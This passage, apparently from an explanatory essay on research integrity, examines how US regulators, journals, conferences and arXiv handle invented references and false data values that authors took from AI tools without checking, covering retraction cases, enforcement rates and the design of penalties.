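| Checked nothing, and reported that two people had extracted the data | Knowing misrepresentation of the method |

The last row is the clearest case because authors know whether they extracted the data themselves. The first example on NIH's list of possible misconduct is "Generating data with AI and claiming it was obtained another way". NIH was probably thinking of invented experiments, but the description also fits an extraction sheet that an AI filled in and the authors credit to two human reviewers.

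ORI published guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. By Ankura's account, it doesn't change the legal standard. An AI detector's result can't be the only basis for a finding, and disclosing the use of AI may help an author's defence but doesn't guarantee protection. Under the guidance, an invented reference may fall outside the definition of fabrication, which concerns data or results, unless the references are themselves data, as they can be in a literature review. In May, NIH had warned more broadly that presenting invented references as real "could constitute data fabrication". An invented standard deviation in a meta-analysis doesn't raise this problem, because it is clearly data.

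Universities aren't required to have a policy on generative AI, but ORI says one may help committees decide cases. Without a policy, a committee has to work out afterwards what careful use would have looked like. *The need for prospective integrity standards for the use of generative AI* argues for setting standards in advance, partly because AI may make unintentional fabrication more common.

### What journals have retracted

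*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes three retractions over invented references. The most instructive is a commentary on the ageing brain, which *PNAS* published in September 2025 and retracted on 6 July 2026. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and hadn't checked the output. Most of the dozen or more references don't appear in public databases. The authors had also used AI to generate a figure, against the journal's rules.

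This is closer to a false data reading than most cases of invented references. The authors say they gave Copilot a code for each work and asked for the matching details, rather than asking it to suggest literature. An ordinary database lookup would have returned those details exactly. Someone who uploads a trial report and asks for the standard deviation in the second table is asking for the same kind of clerical work, and may be just as sure that it needs no checking. But the references in a commentary are probably not data in ORI's sense, so the federal rule might not treat this case as fabrication even if it applied to the authors, who work in Israel.

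The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on biased algorithms in medicine on 28 May 2026. Its only author was an American high school student who had used generative AI to find and understand sources and hadn't verified the references. The retraction notice also mentions evidence of manipulated peer review, which the journal declined to explain, so the case doesn't show how the journal would have treated invented references alone. It does show why state of mind matters, because a school student might well not know what researchers accept as adequate checking, though the paper was equally unreliable whether or not the student knew.

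In the Hong Kong case, a Springer Nature journal published a paper on forty years of fertility change and retracted it two months later, in December 2025. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author was a professor there. The professor asked for the retraction and gave up posts as associate dean and in research administration. The university said the student would go through its disciplinary procedure.

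A retraction over an AI-generated data value is much harder to identify, because the error looks like a human one. The nearest case is a 2025 meta-analysis that claimed ChatGPT can improve students' learning. Misaligned bits' *Retracted* reports that Springer Nature retracted it nearly a year later over "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". By then it had hundreds of citations. In its reported explanation, the publisher doesn't blame AI. Retraction Watch lists a case study that the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted for AI-manipulated imagery, but that case involved an altered image rather than a misread number.

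### Rules for references and rules for data

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) shape the policies of many journals. Since 2023, both have held that an AI tool can't be an author, and that authors must disclose their use of AI and are responsible for what it produces. On that principle, authors answer for a false value just as they do for an invented reference.

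Journals mostly trust authors not to submit fabricated data, while some publishers now have software to check references. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that journals rely mainly on authors to certify that they have followed AI policies. The *Science* journals use automated checks and said they had not found an invented reference in any paper they had published, according to 李 and 梅. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they had tools to verify references, while PLOS was still exploring how to add them.

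Computing conferences have gone further. ICLR's 2026 policy requires authors to disclose their use of language models and forbids them to fabricate or falsify data, whether or not they used one. The conference rejects papers without review for extensive undisclosed use or for invented content. As with suspect reviews, committee members must find concrete evidence before anyone acts, and an AI detector's result isn't enough. They can find that evidence within a minute for an invented reference, but for an invented value they would have to obtain the source.

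ACL found over 100 accepted papers with invented references during final checks for its 2026 conference. Software flagged possible cases, and senior committee members confirmed that the cited works didn't exist. The programme chairs then withdrew the acceptances, and the conference's executive later decided that the papers must go through normal resubmission. The chairs said it made no difference whether a person or an AI model had produced the reference. This is close to strict liability, in which people answer for an outcome whatever their state of mind, and is much harsher than the federal standard.

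EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* had warned that invented references could lead to rejection. In 2026 the conference rejected 258 submissions with 1,166 authors, according to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells a reference checker. The threshold for rejection was at least one reference whose title didn't exist, or at least three in which half or more of the authors were wrong. The organisers also planned to recommend further restrictions on 35 authors who had more than one rejected paper.

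The next conference in the same family, EACL 2027, will run GPTZero's software on every reference in every submission and have senior committee members verify whatever it flags. A single unverifiable reference may get a paper rejected, and may also make all its authors ineligible to submit to EACL in 2027 and 2028.

NeurIPS has concentrated on a different problem, AI-written text. In its 2026 position paper track, which is for arguments about the field, humans must write substantially all of the final paper, though they may use AI in the research. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) under this policy and request evidence of substantial human involvement for another 123. Authors could follow this rule and still report AI readings that nobody had checked.

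arXiv's rule comes closest to covering invented data. As the *Times Higher Education* article *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) explains, the preprint server bans authors for a year if it has "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Besides invented references, the examples include a leftover note from the model saying that "the data in this table is illustrative", which 404 Media also quotes. But such a note catches only the authors who forget to delete it. With the note gone, the same invented table would probably pass. Tay notes that arXiv's Thomas Dietterich announced the penalty on X and not on a formal arXiv page.

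| Rule | Invented references | False data values | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal regulation | Fabrication only if the references are data | Misconduct if the author was at least reckless | Depends on the university and funder |
| ICLR 2026 | Ethics violation | Ban on fabricating or falsifying data | Rejection without review |
| ACL 2026 statement | Every reference must exist | Not mentioned | Withdrawal of acceptance |
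| EACL 2027 integrity policy | Software checks every reference | No equivalent check | Rejection and possible ineligibility in 2027 and 2028 |
| arXiv | Evidence that nobody checked | Placeholder data left in the paper | One-year ban |

Organisations that publish evidence reviews pay more attention to data. In a joint position, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence support RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. They require reviewers to show before publication that their use of AI doesn't compromise the review, whereas conferences mostly punish faults that someone finds afterwards. A team could meet this requirement by testing the tool on a sample of the papers in its review and publishing the result. But unless an editor opens some of the sources, a declaration that the team checked the data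 is only as reliable as the people who sign it.

### How often anyone enforces the rules

Journals have acted on few of the invented references that audits have found. Rock-Torcivia reports that publishers had retracted or corrected only a few papers in the *Lancet* audit, and that no retraction was for invented references and no correction dealt with them. The affected papers included 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews.

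Some editors do more than the rules require. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article with invented references and wrote to the six scholars it had falsely cited, as Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, suspects that most invented citations are never discovered.

ACL and EMNLP checked references systematically and found hundreds of affected papers. This looks like much stronger enforcement, but the figures can't show whether the penalties deter anyone. Nobody knows how many affected papers there would have been without the threat of rejection, and better software will find more cases even if authors become more careful.

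arXiv may lack the staff to apply its rule consistently. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told *Times Higher Education* that thousands of manuscripts a year could qualify for a ban, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv pursues only a few of them, he argued, authors will have little reason to change their habits. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described another difficulty to CERN Courier (2026). Detection tools take a lot of work to test and install, and they soon become outdated as AI models change and authors adapt.

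### How severe the penalties should be

Supporters of heavy penalties point out that the fault is easy to avoid. According to Awesome Capital (2026), former *JAMA* editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara wrote in an editorial alongside the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference and treat it as research misconduct. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed arXiv's ban because science has many rules but few ways to enforce them. She expects the ban to affect mainly paper mills (businesses that sell fake or low-quality papers) and notes that authors can appeal.

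Penalties are also fairer to careful authors. Checking the 120 values behind a 20-trial meta-analysis takes about four hours. A team that skips the check can publish sooner or write more papers, and may compete for the same jobs and grants as a team that does it.

But a penalty deters people only if they are likely enough to be caught. Suppose a one-year ban sets an author back by the equivalent of 200 hours' work. Avoiding the ban is then worth four hours of checking only if the author thinks the chance of a ban is above 2% (4 / 200). Software that looks up every reference can easily raise the chance above that for invented references. For false values, the chance is probably far lower because few people open the sources. Doubling the ban would halve the required chance to 1%, but auditing a few published extraction sheets each year would probably deter more people.

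Dietterich defends arXiv's ban by arguing that if authors didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That suspicion is sensible but so far untested. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, raises the questions of what an invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper, and whether NeurIPS should retract the affected 2025 papers or let the authors correct them. The NeurIPS board had said that it was monitoring developments and that wrong references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Checking the affected papers' main numbers before deciding would be slower than applying a blanket rule, but it would address the reason for distrusting them.

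The risk of false accusations grows with the number of references a program checks. If a conference received 5,000 papers with 40 references each, and its software wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 1,000, it would flag about 200 genuine references, spread over roughly 4% of the papers. This is why ICLR, ACL and EACL all have people confirm the evidence, though people can also fail to find a genuine but obscure thesis. Formal investigations don't always lead to a finding of misconduct. Sweden's national misconduct committee dismissed a case against a professor of responsible AI after allegations of invented references in a recent book, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

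Penalizing every author on a paper will also punish people who had no part in the mistake. The papers that EMNLP rejected averaged about 4.5 authors, most of whom presumably didn't write the faulty reference. Junior researchers are likely to suffer most. Less experienced authors had more untraceable references in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, and a doctoral student can lose more from a two-year exclusion than a professor with a permanent job. But a rule that punished only the person who used the tool would let senior authors sign papers without reading them.

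arXiv has tried to soften its rule. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, but only if they agreed to be on the paper. If someone posts a paper in the name of a collaboration of thousands without its approval, arXiv lets the collaboration identify and punish that person. After the year's ban, authors can ask for reinstatement. Dietterich had said that all their later submissions would first need acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue, but Sigurðsson described this as a condition in some cases, which typically ends after three such papers.

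Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, thinks the whole approach is misguided. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, he calls current checks difficult and error-prone, and suggests that papers carry machine-readable details of each cited work, which a publisher could compare with the official record. But he would rather remove the incentive to pad papers with references. He argues that many references are there mainly to make a paper look scholarly, so conferences should require fewer and expect each to support a specific claim. This would make false references less common without punishing anyone. Requiring fewer wouldn't work for data, because a meta-analysis can't leave out the standard deviations of its trials.

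Severe penalties may also lead authors to hide their mistakes. Suppose a researcher rereads a trial a year after publication and finds that an AI tool supplied a false value. The researcher will probably write to the journal if the likely result is a correction notice, but may be tempted to stay silent if it is a retraction and a misconduct inquiry, especially since no one else is likely to open that trial. ORI's guidance gives some protection because it counts reasonable steps to correct the data as evidence of honest error. A journal could go further and promise that authors who report their own false values will face no penalty unless they lied about how they extracted the data.
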